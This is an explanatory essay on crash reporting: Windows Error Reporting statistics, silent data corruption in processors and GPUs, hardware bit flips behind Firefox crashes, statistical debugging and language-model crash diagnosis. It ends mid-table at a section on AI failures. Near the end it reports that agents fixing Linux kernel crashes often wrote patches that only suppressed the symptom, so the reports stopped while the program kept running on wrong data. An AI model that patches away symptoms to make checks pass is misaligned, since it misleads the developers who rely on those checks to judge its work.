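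The failure rate for three of the programs rose to between 1.9 and 3.9 times its original value, depending on where the points clustered. The rate fell for a fourth program, written in Python. Repeating the original tests with different random numbers changed the number of failures by only 10% to 20%, so chance doesn't explain the larger changes. Those came from the inputs, because the programs contained the same bugs throughout.

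A maker that ranks bugs by count is therefore ranking them for its current users. If an office program becomes popular in schools, crash reports will show the new ranking only after the new users have run into the bugs. If use then settles into a new pattern, the limit eventually returns to N/(et) as programmers fix the bugs those users find.

### Each further fix prevents fewer failures

As programmers fix the most common bugs, failures spread more evenly over the bugs that are left. Glerum and colleagues report that the 500 largest buckets held 65% of all reports for Windows Vista but 58% for its first service pack.

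These percentages alone don't show that users saw fewer failures, because the top 500's share would also have fallen if the number of rare failures had grown. But suppose failures outside the top 500 stayed constant at 35 for every 100 failures that Vista users had originally experienced. Those failures made up 42% of the service pack's reports, so the total would have fallen to 35/0.42, or about 83, a reduction of 17%.

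The next 17% would take more work. In the preview of Office 2010, the second quarter of Word's reports filled 4.7 times as many buckets as the first, the third about 140 times as many, and the last about 1,600 times as many. The true ratios are probably smaller, since WER sometimes split one bug across several buckets, but even if the last figure were ten times too high, the last quarter would still take about 160 times as much work as the first.

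The experiment in *Software reliability* showed a similar pattern without counting crash reports. The logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as the experimenters corrected more errors, which means each correction removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. If that proportion were a half, the first correction would prevent 50 of every 100 original failures, the second 25 and the tenth about 0.1, though the tenth may take as long as the first or longer.

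Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software compared preventive service, in which customers install fixes before the bugs affect them, with corrective service, in which they wait until a bug does. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive service came from fixing a small number of very active bugs, which customers found early in a program's life. After hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to install most of the remaining fixes only once the bugs affected them, because installing a fix takes effort and the fix may contain a mistake.

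Installing a fix for a very rare bug can cause more failures than it prevents, and bugs found late tend to be rare. A bug that causes a failure once every 100 months on average has only a 5% chance of staying unseen through 300 months of use, so most bugs that first appear later are rarer than that, some of them much rarer. Suppose a bug causes one failure in 5,000 years of running time, and a machine will run for another five years. Installing the fix on that machine prevents 0.001 failures on average. If fixes of this kind cause a new failure on one machine in 500, installing it also causes 0.002 failures on average, twice as many as it prevents.

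Adams was writing about customers who chose and installed fixes themselves. Automatic updates have since removed most of that effort, but they haven't changed the risk that a fix will cause new failures. On a billion machines, the same fix would prevent a million failures over five years and cause two million. Security flaws are an exception because an attacker can trigger a rare bug on purpose, which makes its failure rate in ordinary use a poor measure of the danger.

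Crash reports can improve these odds by exposing bad fixes. Microsoft and some other companies watch the number of reports after each major release to check that the old failures have declined and to catch new ones. If a fix introduces a common crash, programmers can see it and correct it soon after the update goes out. But if the fix for a rare bug introduces another equally rare one, the new bug would be just as hard to notice.

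## Which failures never produce a report?

Crash reporting counts only the failures whose reports reach the maker. Some visible crashes go uncounted because the user declines to send a report or the computer can't send one. Other failures never generate a report because the operating system doesn't detect them.

### Lost reports

Glerum and colleagues estimated from measurements on more than 100,000 computers that users sent 40% to 50% of reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on Vista. The consent rate almost doubled when Vista let users agree once to all future reports.

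If reports go missing at random, the ranking of common bugs barely changes, for the same reason that Mozilla can rank them from a 10% sample. But fixes come later. Suppose that each failure has a probability *r* of producing a report, and each report has a one-in-*d* chance of leading to a fix. A failure then leads to a fix with probability *r*/*d*, and Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate, Nd/(et), becomes

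Nd/(e × r × t)

With *r* at 45%, the limit is 2.2 times as high as it would be if users sent every report, and with *r* at 75%, it is 1.3 times as high. As *r* approaches zero, the limit grows without bound. A bug whose failures never produce a report will keep causing them at its original rate until someone finds it another way.

Differences in reporting rates also distort the ranking of bugs. Suppose two bugs each cause 10,000 failures, one on home computers that send 80% of their reports and the other in companies whose administrators allow only 20% through. The first bug will appear four times as common as the second, and collecting more reports at the same rates will not correct the error.

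The most serious crashes are among the easiest to lose, since the computer that failed has to send the report. For example, when a program used up its stack space, Windows' normal method of handling exceptions could fail too, and Windows sent no report. Microsoft rewrote part of the core of Windows so that it would start the reporting program even then. A computer that never starts again after a blue screen still sends no report.

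Crash reports from pre-release testers can also mislead because, as the Vista trials showed, testers differ from ordinary customers. During the trial of Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, nearly 5% of crash reports came from computers with overclocked processors, which the owner has set to run faster than the manufacturer intended. WER could identify these computers because the new minidumps recorded the processor's rated and measured speeds. After the release, the share fell to about 1%. A team that ranked crashes during the trial would have given overclocking about five times the weight it deserved. The average could mislead even after release, because overclocked machines later sent 1% to 2% of all reports but about 12% of those from 64-bit versions of Windows.

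### Processors that give wrong answers

When the school program divides by zero, the processor detects the problem and alerts the operating system. But a faulty processor can add two numbers, get the wrong answer and carry on. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

Most software relies on the assumption that a processor core, one of the units on a chip that carry out instructions, either works correctly or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes cores at Google that did neither, which the company named "mercurial". They had passed the manufacturer's tests, and often the only symptom was a wrong result.

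The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes the paper's account of the discovery. A large data-analysis system began producing wrong answers after a programmer changed a shared library. The change was correct, but it made servers use certain rare instructions more heavily, and those instructions malfunctioned on a few machines. One core consistently made the same mistake when encrypting data. It could decrypt its own output, so a test on that core alone would have passed. Every other core decrypted the same data into gibberish.

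The post also retells a case from Facebook, now Meta. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size, and sometimes got zero for a file that wasn't empty. The program skipped those files, and they went missing from a database. Engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one machine, whose system logs showed nothing wrong. When the core raised 1.1 to the power of 53 and rounded down, it always returned 0 instead of 156, though it correctly returned 142 for the power of 52. The engineers eventually cut the code that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60.

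A crash report could not have helped with the missing files, because nothing crashed where the mistake occurred. The fault also depended on the exact numbers involved, and nobody can test a processor on every possible pair.

Google reported a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) reported about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. The Google and Meta rates include only detected faults, so the true rates are probably higher.

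Two of Meta's tools look for faulty chips by running calculations with known answers. One tests each machine during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to cover all of them. The other runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers them in days. A third tool, Hardware Sentinel, examines the exceptions that programs raise and looks for patterns that point to a particular core, without running any tests. Meta says it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. A core that miscalculates silently will sometimes corrupt a memory address and crash a program, so crash data can reveal a silent fault if engineers group the crashes by core instead of by bug.

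### Corruption during AI training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. The paper also cites Google's estimate of one silent corruption event every week or two during Gemini's training.

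The GPUs exchange results at every step, so one wrong number can spread to all of them. Sometimes it becomes a "not a number" value, which marks an undefined result and spreads until the whole cluster stops. In other cases the numbers stay within a believable range, and training appears to progress while the model fails to improve. Meta says the effects can take weeks or months to become visible.

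The most detailed evidence comes from *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance clusters. Their temperatures, clock speeds and error counters looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective ones. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards, so testing new hardware is not enough.

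In one case engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two and jumped again in the fifth and sixth, at different steps. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same step each time. Engineers still tend to suspect the code first, and according to Zheng and colleagues they often lose days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

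Finding the GPU responsible is hard because it may fail very rarely. When the researchers repeated the work that had first raised an alarm, some GPUs failed every time, while others failed in as little as a millionth of one percent of attempts. They calculate that using the usual method of repeating the work to find a GPU that fails once in 10,000 attempts would take as much computing power as training about three models.

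ByteDance's SDCHunter divides the cluster in half and gives both halves the same data. If every GPU is healthy, the halves should produce identical results down to the last bit, so the first difference shows which part of the cluster to examine. The system then repeats the step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it reaches the faulty GPU.

This works only if healthy GPUs always produce identical results, and normally they don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. ByteDance therefore made every calculation run in a fixed order, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. SDCHunter has resolved 40 incidents and cut the time for a diagnosis from days to under an hour, but it starts only after something looks wrong. The 23 GPUs are also only the defective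 ones that ByteDance caught, so the standard tests may miss more than 60% of all defective GPUs.

*TrainSDC* (2026) tests a detector that runs throughout training. The detector recalculates one part of the model's work and checks another part less directly. Either check can make the system repeat a training step before updating the model's weights. The researchers deliberately corrupted numbers in two small models and measured how often the system detected the errors.

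| Model | 10 numbers corrupted | 1,000 corrupted | 100,000 corrupted | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43% | 84% | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41% | 69% | 78% | 63% |

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults. It caught every fault placed directly in the part it recalculated, and missed only faults elsewhere. Recalculating everything would catch more but would roughly double the computation needed for training. The faults were artificial and the models were far smaller than the ones companies now train, so the percentages may not hold on a real cluster.

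### Flaws that only an attacker triggers

A security flaw is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for example to run commands on someone else's computer. Many such flaws are triggered only by an input that almost never occurs by accident. Suppose a program mishandles a file only if eight particular bytes have one exact value. If those bytes were random in ordinary files, each file would have a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of triggering the bug. A billion people who each opened a hundred files a day would trigger it about once in 500,000 years. An attacker can write the eight bytes into a file and trigger it every time.

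Crash reports therefore rarely reveal such a flaw before someone attacks it. They may not reveal it afterwards either, because a successful attack usually leaves the program running.

Crash reports can miss a serious flaw, as they did with the one in Windows that Microsoft calls MS08-067, after the bulletin that announced the fix in October 2008. It let an attacker take control of a computer over the network without a password and use it to attack others. LevelBlue's *10 Years On*, a set of interviews with people who handled the response, says it affected everything from Windows NT to a test version of Windows 7. WER had been running since 1999 and was receiving more than a billion reports a month by about 2007, but Microsoft did not know about the flaw until somebody began to exploit it.

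### Attacks that caused crashes

Microsoft still discovered MS08-067 through WER, because the attackers' program sometimes failed. John Lambert, who led the search, told the story on the podcast Darknet Diaries.

The idea came from an earlier attack. In 2007 a customer told Microsoft that someone had broken in through the Windows DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. Lambert and some colleagues looked through that program's crash reports. The program hardly ever crashed, and the only reports then coming in were from failed attacks, so Microsoft could have found the flaw before the customer called.

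Lambert began to study why attacks fail. An attack written for the English version of Windows, for instance, may crash the Chinese version because the two differ slightly internally. Lambert then narrowed the billion monthly reports to the programs and situations that attackers favour. In Word, that meant crashes while a document was opening, since few attackers would rely on a user working for an hour and then choosing a particular menu.

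On September 25, 2008, Lambert opened a crash report from Service Host, a Windows program. Attacks on an older flaw, which many users had not patched, had already produced millions of reports of crashes in the program. The attack code on the stack in this report used a technique that Lambert had never seen in those attacks. The minidump's module list showed that the computer already had the fix for the older flaw, so the attacker had to be using a different one.

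Lambert could not find the flaw in the Windows code, and a colleague, Andrew, took a couple of days to find it. Until then, they had only one report and could not be sure the flaw existed. Over the following weeks, Microsoft saw one or two attacks a day, then twelve on October 15. It released the fix 17 days after the formal response began.

Nobody knew how many attacks had succeeded. Lambert could not tell whether one attempt in a hundred crashed or one in a thousand, so the twelve crashes could have meant 1,200 attacks that day or 12,000. Logs that Microsoft later recovered from the attackers' systems showed that the attackers had been preparing to attack on a larger scale. Lambert believes they could have gone unnoticed for years with a more reliable program and carefully chosen targets.

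The MS08-067 flaw had only one report in September, but it was more dangerous than most flaws with millions of reports. Programmers who worked through the buckets from largest to smallest would never have reached that report. Lambert found it by knowing what an attack looks like. After the fix came out, other attackers studied it to learn how the flaw worked. The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, later infected about ten million computers, many through this flaw.

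By contrast, the Renos malware of 2007 caused almost 1.2 million reports a day at its peak. An infected computer was useless to its owner, but it could still start far enough to send reports and receive updates. On February 27, Microsoft released a way to detect the malware, and within three days reports had fallen below 100,000 a day.

The head of Leviathan, the security company that searches crash reports for attacks, told Dark Reading that attacks fail more often than they succeed. Crash reports cannot establish this because they record only the failures, though it may be true of attacks on a varied collection of computers. The reports are a good way to catch careless or unlucky attackers, but a skilled attacker who tests a program on the right version of Windows may never cause a crash.

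### Making silent failures visible

Programmers can turn some silent failures into reports by adding checks of their own. In the school program, a blank mark counts as zero and makes the average too low. An assert could detect this:

```
print_class(class):
    if (marks entered) < (pupils in class):
        send a report and carry on
    print the class's name and average(class.marks)
```

WER accepts reports from checks in programs that keep running, which Microsoft calls ship asserts. A timer assert sends a report when a task takes too long. If the programmer expects a class to print within ten seconds, any slower case can produce a report, even though nothing has crashed or frozen.

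Windows Vista applied a similar check to the computer's memory. When the processor is idle, Windows fills unused blocks of memory, called pages, with zeros. Every sixteenth time a program needed a new page, Vista checked whether the page still held only zeros. If it found a one, something had written to unused memory, and Vista created a report. Glerum and colleagues traced some of these reports to a hardware component that could handle only 31-bit memory addresses, and others to a brand of laptop that corrupted memory when it woke from sleep. Checking one page in sixteen was enough because so many computers had the same faults. If 1,600 computers each received one damaged page, about 100 would report it.

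GWP-ASan, which Google uses in Chrome and Android, looks for programs that misuse their own memory. A program may write past the end of a block it has reserved and damage whatever comes next. Often it crashes only much later, in unrelated code, or never crashes. GWP-ASan selects a small random sample of blocks and places each one beside a page that the processor will refuse to access. If the program runs over the edge of a selected block, it crashes immediately, and the report shows the faulty instruction. The tool also prevents access to a selected block after the program has released it, which catches code that keeps using it.

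Checking every block would make programs too slow for ordinary use, so the tool checks only a sample and relies on having many users. This exposes common silent failures but leaves rare ones almost as hidden as before. If the tool checks one block in 10,000, a bug that damages memory a million times a day across all users will produce about 100 reports a day, while a bug that does so once a day will produce one report every 27 years on average.

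Every one of these checks needs a rule that a computer can apply without knowing the right answer in advance.

| Check | Rule | A failure that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assert in the school program | Every pupil has a mark | A teacher types 56 instead of 65 |
| Timer | Printing takes under ten seconds | A wrong average that prints quickly |
| Zeroed pages | Unused memory stays zero | Damage to memory that a program is using |
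| GWP-ASan | A program uses only memory it has reserved | A wrong value written inside the correct block |
| Two halves of a GPU cluster | The same calculation gives the same result | A software bug that affects both halves equally |

The rules about memory and arithmetic apply to almost any program, so Microsoft or Google can write the check once and run it on millions of computers. The rule about marks applies only to the school program, and someone who understands that program has to write it. Even then, the rule won't catch a 56 entered for a pupil who earned 65, because 56 is also a valid mark. Someone would have to compare the entry with the marked exam paper to find the mistake.

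## When does a report point to the wrong cause?

A crash report records where a program stopped, but the cause may be code that finished running minutes earlier, another company's driver or a worn-out memory chip. One such bug or hardware fault can produce thousands of reports that all point programmers to correct code.

### Crashing on another component's mistake

Suppose the school program has an add-in from another company that prints name badges. The add-in reserves eight bytes of memory for a first name and copies the name there without checking its length. The next eight bytes belong to the school program, which uses them to store the address of the class's marks. Then the teacher prints a badge for Maria-Antonietta, whose name takes up sixteen bytes:

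| Bytes | Purpose | Contents before | Contents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | The add-in's space for a name | empty | `Maria-An` |
| 9–16 | The school program's record of where the marks are | a valid address | `tonietta` |

Nothing fails yet, because the add-in runs as part of the school program and is allowed to write to all sixteen bytes. Ten minutes later the teacher prints the class average. The function `average` fetches the address but gets eight letters, which the processor treats as an enormous number, and tries to read memory that does not exist. The stack trace lists `average`, `print_class` and `main`. It does not include the add-in, whose function returned ten minutes earlier, so Windows Error Reporting (WER) would use its frame priorities to attribute the crash to `average`.

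A careful programmer might notice that the bad address spells part of a name. But if the neighbouring bytes had held something else, the program would have crashed in a different function or printed a wrong mark. Reports of one bug in the add-in can therefore end up in many small buckets, each labelled with a different function that did not cause the fault, and none of the buckets may rank high enough for anyone to open.

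*Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (Liblit, Naik and colleagues, 2005) describes a crash in EXIF, an open-source image-processing program. When the program loaded certain files, one function returned early and skipped the line that reserved memory for an entry. A different function later tried to save the entry, passed its meaningless address to `memcpy` and crashed. The stack trace contained the saving function but not the loading function, where the mistake was. In the calculator program BC, a crash came so long after the faulty write that the stack held nothing useful.

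Liblit and colleagues studied five programs and found that the stack trace helped isolate the cause in about half the cases and contained essentially no information about it in the other half. They had planted the bugs in one program themselves and ran all five on random inputs, so the proportion could be quite different for crashes among ordinary users.

### Faulty memory in Firefox crashes

In a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, a Mozilla manager said the company's engineers had sometimes spent a day or two on a new crash and concluded that it was impossible. Gabriele Svelto, who is in charge of Firefox's stability, came across such crashes when colleagues were debugging the garbage collector, which finds and frees memory the browser no longer needs. The collector reads huge amounts of memory, so it is more likely than other code to encounter a damaged address.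 The crash reports then accumulate under the collector's name and look like a bug in it.

Svelto designed a test for bit flips, which are changes to a single binary digit in memory. Suppose Firefox has memory at addresses 0x10000000 to 0x100FFFFF and crashes while trying to read 0x50000010. The leading digit 5 is 0101 in binary, which differs from 1, or 0001, in one place. Flipping that bit gives 0x10000010, a valid address, so a bit flip may have caused the crash. Mozilla's software first subtracts any offset that the crashing instruction added, then looks for a single flip that would make the address valid. The address `tonietta` would fail the test because making it valid would require changing several bits.

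An ordinary bug can also produce an address that is wrong by one bit. Svelto says this is rare and that only one kind of off-by-one mistake causes false alarms with any frequency.

In March 2026 Svelto published figures for one week of reports:

| Step | Crashes | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible bit flips | 25,000 of 470,000 | 5% | Count |
| Allowing for missed cases | about 50,000 of 470,000 | up to 10% | Svelto's estimate that the test misses at least half |
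| Leaving out exhausted memory and similar causes | about 50,000 of 330,000 | about 15% | The same estimate, with fewer crashes in the total |

The 330,000 total in the last row was calculated from the 15% and implies that about 30% of the crashes came from exhausted resources. Without the doubling, the 15% would be just under 8%.

The test probably misses some cases. For example, much of Firefox is written in Rust, a programming language with many built-in checks. A flipped bit may make one of those checks fail, and the program then shuts down in an orderly way that leaves no bad address to examine. But Svelto did not measure how many cases the test misses, so the 5% is much better supported than the 10%. Both figures are shares of crashes, not of users, and a computer with bad memory crashes more often than others.

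Mozilla also tests the memory directly. When the whole browser crashes, the crash reporter can write patterns into up to one gibibyte of memory (about a billion bytes), read them back and check that they match. The test stops after three seconds. It has found one real hardware fault for every two crashes that the address test flagged.

This strongly supports the general claim, since a healthy chip should return what the program wrote. It doesn't confirm half of the flagged crashes individually, because Svelto does not report how often the memory test finds faults after crashes that the address test did not flag. That rate would help show how well the two tests agree.

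The FOSDEM talk compared crash rates by the age of the computer, estimated from the processor model. Among users with computers one to three years old, about 0.3% had a crash on a given day. Mozilla assumed that Firefox caused all of these crashes, which probably overstates its share. At around six years, the figure passed 0.6%. On that assumption, a crash on a computer of that age was about as likely to have an outside cause as to come from a Firefox bug. Outside causes included bad memory, overclocking, malware and having three antivirus products installed.

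### Hardware faults on a million PCs

Firefox runs as an ordinary program and can read only its own memory. In *Cycles, Cells and Platters*, Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan (2011) used WER data on crashes of Windows itself, from about 950,000 consumer PCs over eight months of 2008. They counted only three kinds of failure that they could confidently attribute to hardware: errors that the processor or its closest components detected in themselves, single flipped bits in the memory holding the core of Windows, and disks that failed to return data Windows needed to keep running.

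To find flipped bits, researchers compared the code in each minidump with the original. In one example, a byte had changed from 53 to 73 in hexadecimal, a difference of one bit. This turned a one-byte instruction into a two-byte jump, which sent the processor into an unrelated function. Software is unlikely to have made the change, because the processor blocks programs from writing to most of this code.

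Nightingale and colleagues found over six times as many single-bit errors as multi-bit ones, which points to the memory itself rather than a faulty device writing stray bytes to it. Only eight of the 255 wrong values a byte can take differ from the right one by a single bit, so stray bytes should produce about 30 times as many multi-bit errors as single-bit ones.

The table gives the chance of a crash for the 124,591 computers that had run for at least 30 days in total:

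| Failure | First crash | Second, after one | Third, after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 1.7 |
| Flipped bit in Windows code | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 2.0 |
| Disk | 1 in 270 | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 1.7 |

A computer that had crashed once from a processor fault was about 65 times as likely to have a second such crash as a computer was to have a first. If cosmic rays or other passing events caused most of these crashes, a second would be about as likely as a first. The high rate of repeats suggests that particular machines have lasting defects.

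Repeated crashes in unrelated code on one computer are a good sign of bad hardware, but a software maker can see this pattern only if it can tell which reports came from the same computer. Svelto says that knowing this would make bad hardware very easy to diagnose. However, Mozilla designed its reports so that nobody can trace them to one user, and it has to look for evidence within each crash instead.

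The study by Nightingale and colleagues cannot show whether Svelto's 10% figure is right. The Windows code they checked takes up only about 1.5% of a typical computer's memory, and most hardware failures look exactly like software failures. They therefore give no figure for hardware's share of all crashes.

They did find that even slight overclocking made a computer significantly less reliable. WER's count of overclocked machines alone could not have shown this. Suppose such machines send 2% of crash reports. They are unusually unreliable only if they make up less than 2% of all machines.

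Software can fix some hardware faults. The processor flaw of 2007 showed up in WER as a jump in machine checks, which are alerts about errors detected within the processor. The manufacturer fixed it by changing the microcode, the internal instructions that control how a processor runs a program. A worn-out memory chip can't be fixed this way, though an operating system can avoid the damaged part if its location is known. Svelto would like Firefox to tell users that their memory may be failing, but worries that the message would look like one of the many scams claiming that a computer is broken.

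### Six top causes, one virus

Other software on the computer can also crowd out a program's own bugs. Raymond Chen (2008), in *Another interesting detail from the analysis of Windows Error Reporting data*, lists the most common causes of crashes in Explorer, the program that displays the Windows desktop and folders. The numbers are in unspecified units:

| Rank | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virus, version 2 | 6 million |
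| 2 | Virus, version 3 | 5.5 million |
| 3 | Virus, version 1 | 5 million |
| 4 | Virus, version 1 | 4.5 million |
| 5 | Virus, version 2 | 4.5 million |
| 6 | Virus, version 2 | 4 million |
| 7 | A bug in Explorer | 50,000 |

The six virus entries add up to 29.5 million reports, 590 times as many as the most common actual bug. Chen does not name the virus. A programmer who worked down this list looking for mistakes in Explorer would have wasted their effort on the first six entries. The counts were still useful to Microsoft's anti-malware team, because a sudden new category of crashes may mean that a new virus is spreading.

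### The driver that appeared in no stack trace

Thousands of reports together often reveal a cause that a single report may not show. Glerum and colleagues describe a surge of crashes in the part of Windows that records system events. The stack traces led to Microsoft's own code. But when WER pointed to code with a good reputation, the team also looked for anything else the crashing computers had in common, and in this case 96% of them were running the same driver from another company.

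That percentage means little until one knows how common the driver is. Glerum and colleagues say only that its market share was well below 96%. Suppose it was 10%, and that 1,000 out of a million computers crashed in this way:

| | With the driver | Without the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Computers that crashed | 960 | 40 |
| Crashes per 100,000 computers | 960 | 4.4 |

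Computers with the driver were 216 times as likely to crash as those without it. If the driver had been irrelevant, about 100 of the 1,000 crashing computers would have had it, give or take ten. If 90% of all computers had the driver, finding it on 96% of the crashing ones would mean that computers with it were only 2.7 times as likely to crash. If 96% of all computers had it, the same finding would be no evidence that the driver was involved.

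The comparison needs many reports. If a bucket holds only three, a driver installed on 10% of computers has a one-in-1,000 chance of being on all three by coincidence. A programmer who checks 1,000 such drivers should expect one false lead. Rare bugs are therefore harder to diagnose, as well as less urgent to fix.

Microsoft estimated the driver's share from all its other error reports, since each one lists the loaded modules. But computers that send crash reports are not a random sample. A driver that causes many other crashes will look more common than it is, so the comparison will show too small a difference.

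Even a strong association can point to the wrong cause. The speaker at FOSDEM was once asked whether a record burst of gamma radiation in late 2022 had affected Firefox's crash rate. Crashes did spike that day, but the cause was an update that a major antivirus company had released the same day. Similarly, a driver might be common among crashing computers because it comes with a laptop model that has faulty memory. In Microsoft's case, the other company confirmed the cause when it examined its driver and found the bug.

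Programmers can also use stored memory dumps to test an explanation. While investigating a problem with a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use a shared resource, Microsoft's engineers wrote a short expression to find which thread held the lock. They ran it on 10,000 dumps to see how often it was the same thread, and the results led to a fix.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

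The driver comparison uses facts about the computer. In a method called statistical debugging, Liblit and colleagues applied the same idea to conditions inside a program. They added checks that recorded, for example, whether a branch was taken or whether one number was larger than another. Each run produced a report of which conditions had been true and whether the run failed. They then looked for conditions that made failure more likely.

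It isn't enough to find conditions that are always true when the program fails. Suppose a new version of the school program contains this code and prints one class per run:

```
heading = class.name
count = number of marks
if count == 0:                           (1)
    heading = "New class"                (2)
print heading, (sum of marks) / count
```

Every run in which `count` is zero crashes. Every run in which the heading is "New class" just after line 2 also crashes, but the heading does not cause the crash, because the program is already certain to fail by the time it reaches line 2.

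Liblit and colleagues therefore subtract the chance of failure among all runs that checked a condition from the chance among runs in which it was true. For a condition *P*, let F and S be the numbers of failed and successful runs in which *P* was true, and let F₀ and S₀ be the numbers in which the program reached the check at all, whatever the result. Then

Increase(*P*) = F/(F + S) − F₀/(F₀ + S₀)

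Suppose that 60 of 1,000 runs fail, 50 because of an empty class and 10 because of an unrelated bug:

| Condition | F | S | F₀ | S₀ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` is 0 at line 1 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 940 | 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94 |
| Heading is "New class" after line 2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Class name has an accent | 12 | 188 | 60 | 940 | 0.06 − 0.06 = 0 |

Only the empty class raises the chance of failure. The score points to the line where the run first went wrong, which may be far from the line where it stopped.

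A program may have several bugs, so the method ranks conditions by a combination of this score and the number of failures they account for. It then discards every run in which the top condition was true and ranks the remaining conditions again. This simulates fixing the most important bug and then looking at what remains. For the music player Rhythmbox, the method reduced 857,384 conditions to 15.

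Liblit and colleagues tested it on MOSS, a program that detects plagiarism, after adding nine known bugs. Seven of these caused failures in the test runs, and the first eight conditions on the final list included a good indicator of each. For EXIF, the list had three conditions, and each led to a different, previously unknown bug in under twenty minutes. One was the size check in the loading function, the mistake that the stack trace had hidden. Between 10 and 40 recorded failures were enough to isolate each bug in the experiments, but the rarest bug took about 21,000 runs to produce enough failures.

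One of the seven MOSS bugs caused wrong output but never a crash. The method handled it the same way, but the researchers had to run a correct version of MOSS alongside to learn which runs had failed.

These scores cannot be calculated from ordinary crash reports, which come only from failed runs. Without the 940 successful runs in the example, both fractions would equal 1 for every condition, and every score would be zero. The driver comparison avoids this problem by using crashes from other bugs as the control group. This works for facts that every report contains, such as the list of modules.

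To collect successful runs, a maker has to add checks to software that is working properly. Liblit and colleagues kept the overhead low by running each check at random, as rarely as once in 100 times for code that runs often. Microsoft still chose not to run such checks routinely. In its 30-day trial of MSN Explorer, fewer than 1% of users had any failure, so nearly everyone would have had the overhead of the checks without producing a failed run.

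### Diagnosis by language models

Language models can now read a crash report together with the program's code and suggest a cause. *Holmes* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on users' crashes. It describes a system for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with 70 million lines of code. The system first gathers the code in the stack trace, the relevant log entries from the last minute before the crash and the threads most likely to be involved. A language model then requests further functions that might explain the crash, in up to three rounds, and writes a diagnosis.

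Senior developers had already worked out the causes of 73 crashes from the app's 500 most common groups. Holmes identified the faulty function in 88% of them and the root cause in 66%. A language model that received only the stack trace and the error type scored 42% and 36%. Removing only the logs lowered Holmes's root-cause score to 52%, so much of the improvement came from better evidence.

Holmes had the most trouble with crashes that the developers classed as external, such as those caused by corrupted files or misuse of another company's code. These crashes also mislead people, and Holmes found the root cause of only three of the ten. In one case it identified the invalid memory access but not the earlier overrun that had caused it. The developers' list of possible causes has no entry for faulty hardware, so the test cannot show whether Holmes would recognise a bit flip.

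In everyday use, a diagnosis takes about 77 seconds and costs 13 cents, while a developer needs two to three hours for a complex crash. During a month-long trial, developers accepted 78% of the diagnoses without looking further into the logs, compared with 66% accuracy in the test. The trial and the test covered different crashes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but some developers may have accepted wrong explanations.

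*Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models can add useful detail to crash reports. The first suggested fault location was right 11% of the time with the original reports and 40% to 43% of the time with reports that a model had expanded.

Repairing the bug is harder, and so is scoring the repair. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fix 534 bugs in the Linux kernel. Fuzzing had found the bugs, so each came with an input that reproduced the crash, which a user's report rarely contains. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of its patches had the same logic as the developers' fix. The share of valid repairs lies between those two figures, since a different patch can also be correct. Stronger models have appeared since.

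Many of the other patches removed only the symptom. Some made the function return before it reached the crash, and others replaced a bad value with an acceptable one. Huang and colleagues also let another model, Gemini 3 Pro, check whether its patch had stopped the crash. Its success rate at stopping crashes rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developers' fix stayed at 15%.

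A patch of this kind would look like a success in crash statistics because the reports would stop. But the program would keep running with wrong data and no longer show any sign of it.

Other tests on the Linux kernel give very different success rates. *kAgent* (2025) reports repairing up to 54.5% of crashes, or 65% when the system was told which files to change. In *SoK*, the survey of kernel bugs, no standard method that had to find the fault itself repaired more than five of 80 crashes, though these methods located the fault far more often. The two papers tested different methods and probably applied different standards for a repair, since *SoK* used several language models and human inspection to judge the patches.

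Syzbot, the service that finds and reports these crashes, now also drafts fixes with AI, according to a session description for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026). A human reviewer can question a patch, reject it or send it on under their own name. By early August 2026, Linux developers had accepted nine of the patches into Linux.

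## Do the failures of AI systems report themselves?

Most failures of AI systems are not reported automatically. When a language model gives a bad answer, the operating system has nothing to detect, so companies that run models have had to find other ways to learn of these failures.

### Why a wrong answer looks normal

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computer uses the text so far and the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

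Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot for the average of 60, 70 and 71, which is 67. If the model gives "67" a probability of 95% and "62" a probability of 3%, and the computer picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about three teachers in a hundred will get 62. The server does the same work for both answers, and in either case its log will show a request, a reply of a certain length and a code that means success.

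An assert would have to recalculate the average to catch this mistake. People also ask chatbots questions that no formula can answer, such as whether to apologise to a colleague.

Some failures of AI systems do raise alarms, though each has a close relative that does not:

| Failure with an alarm | What raises it | Similar failure without one |
|---|---|---|
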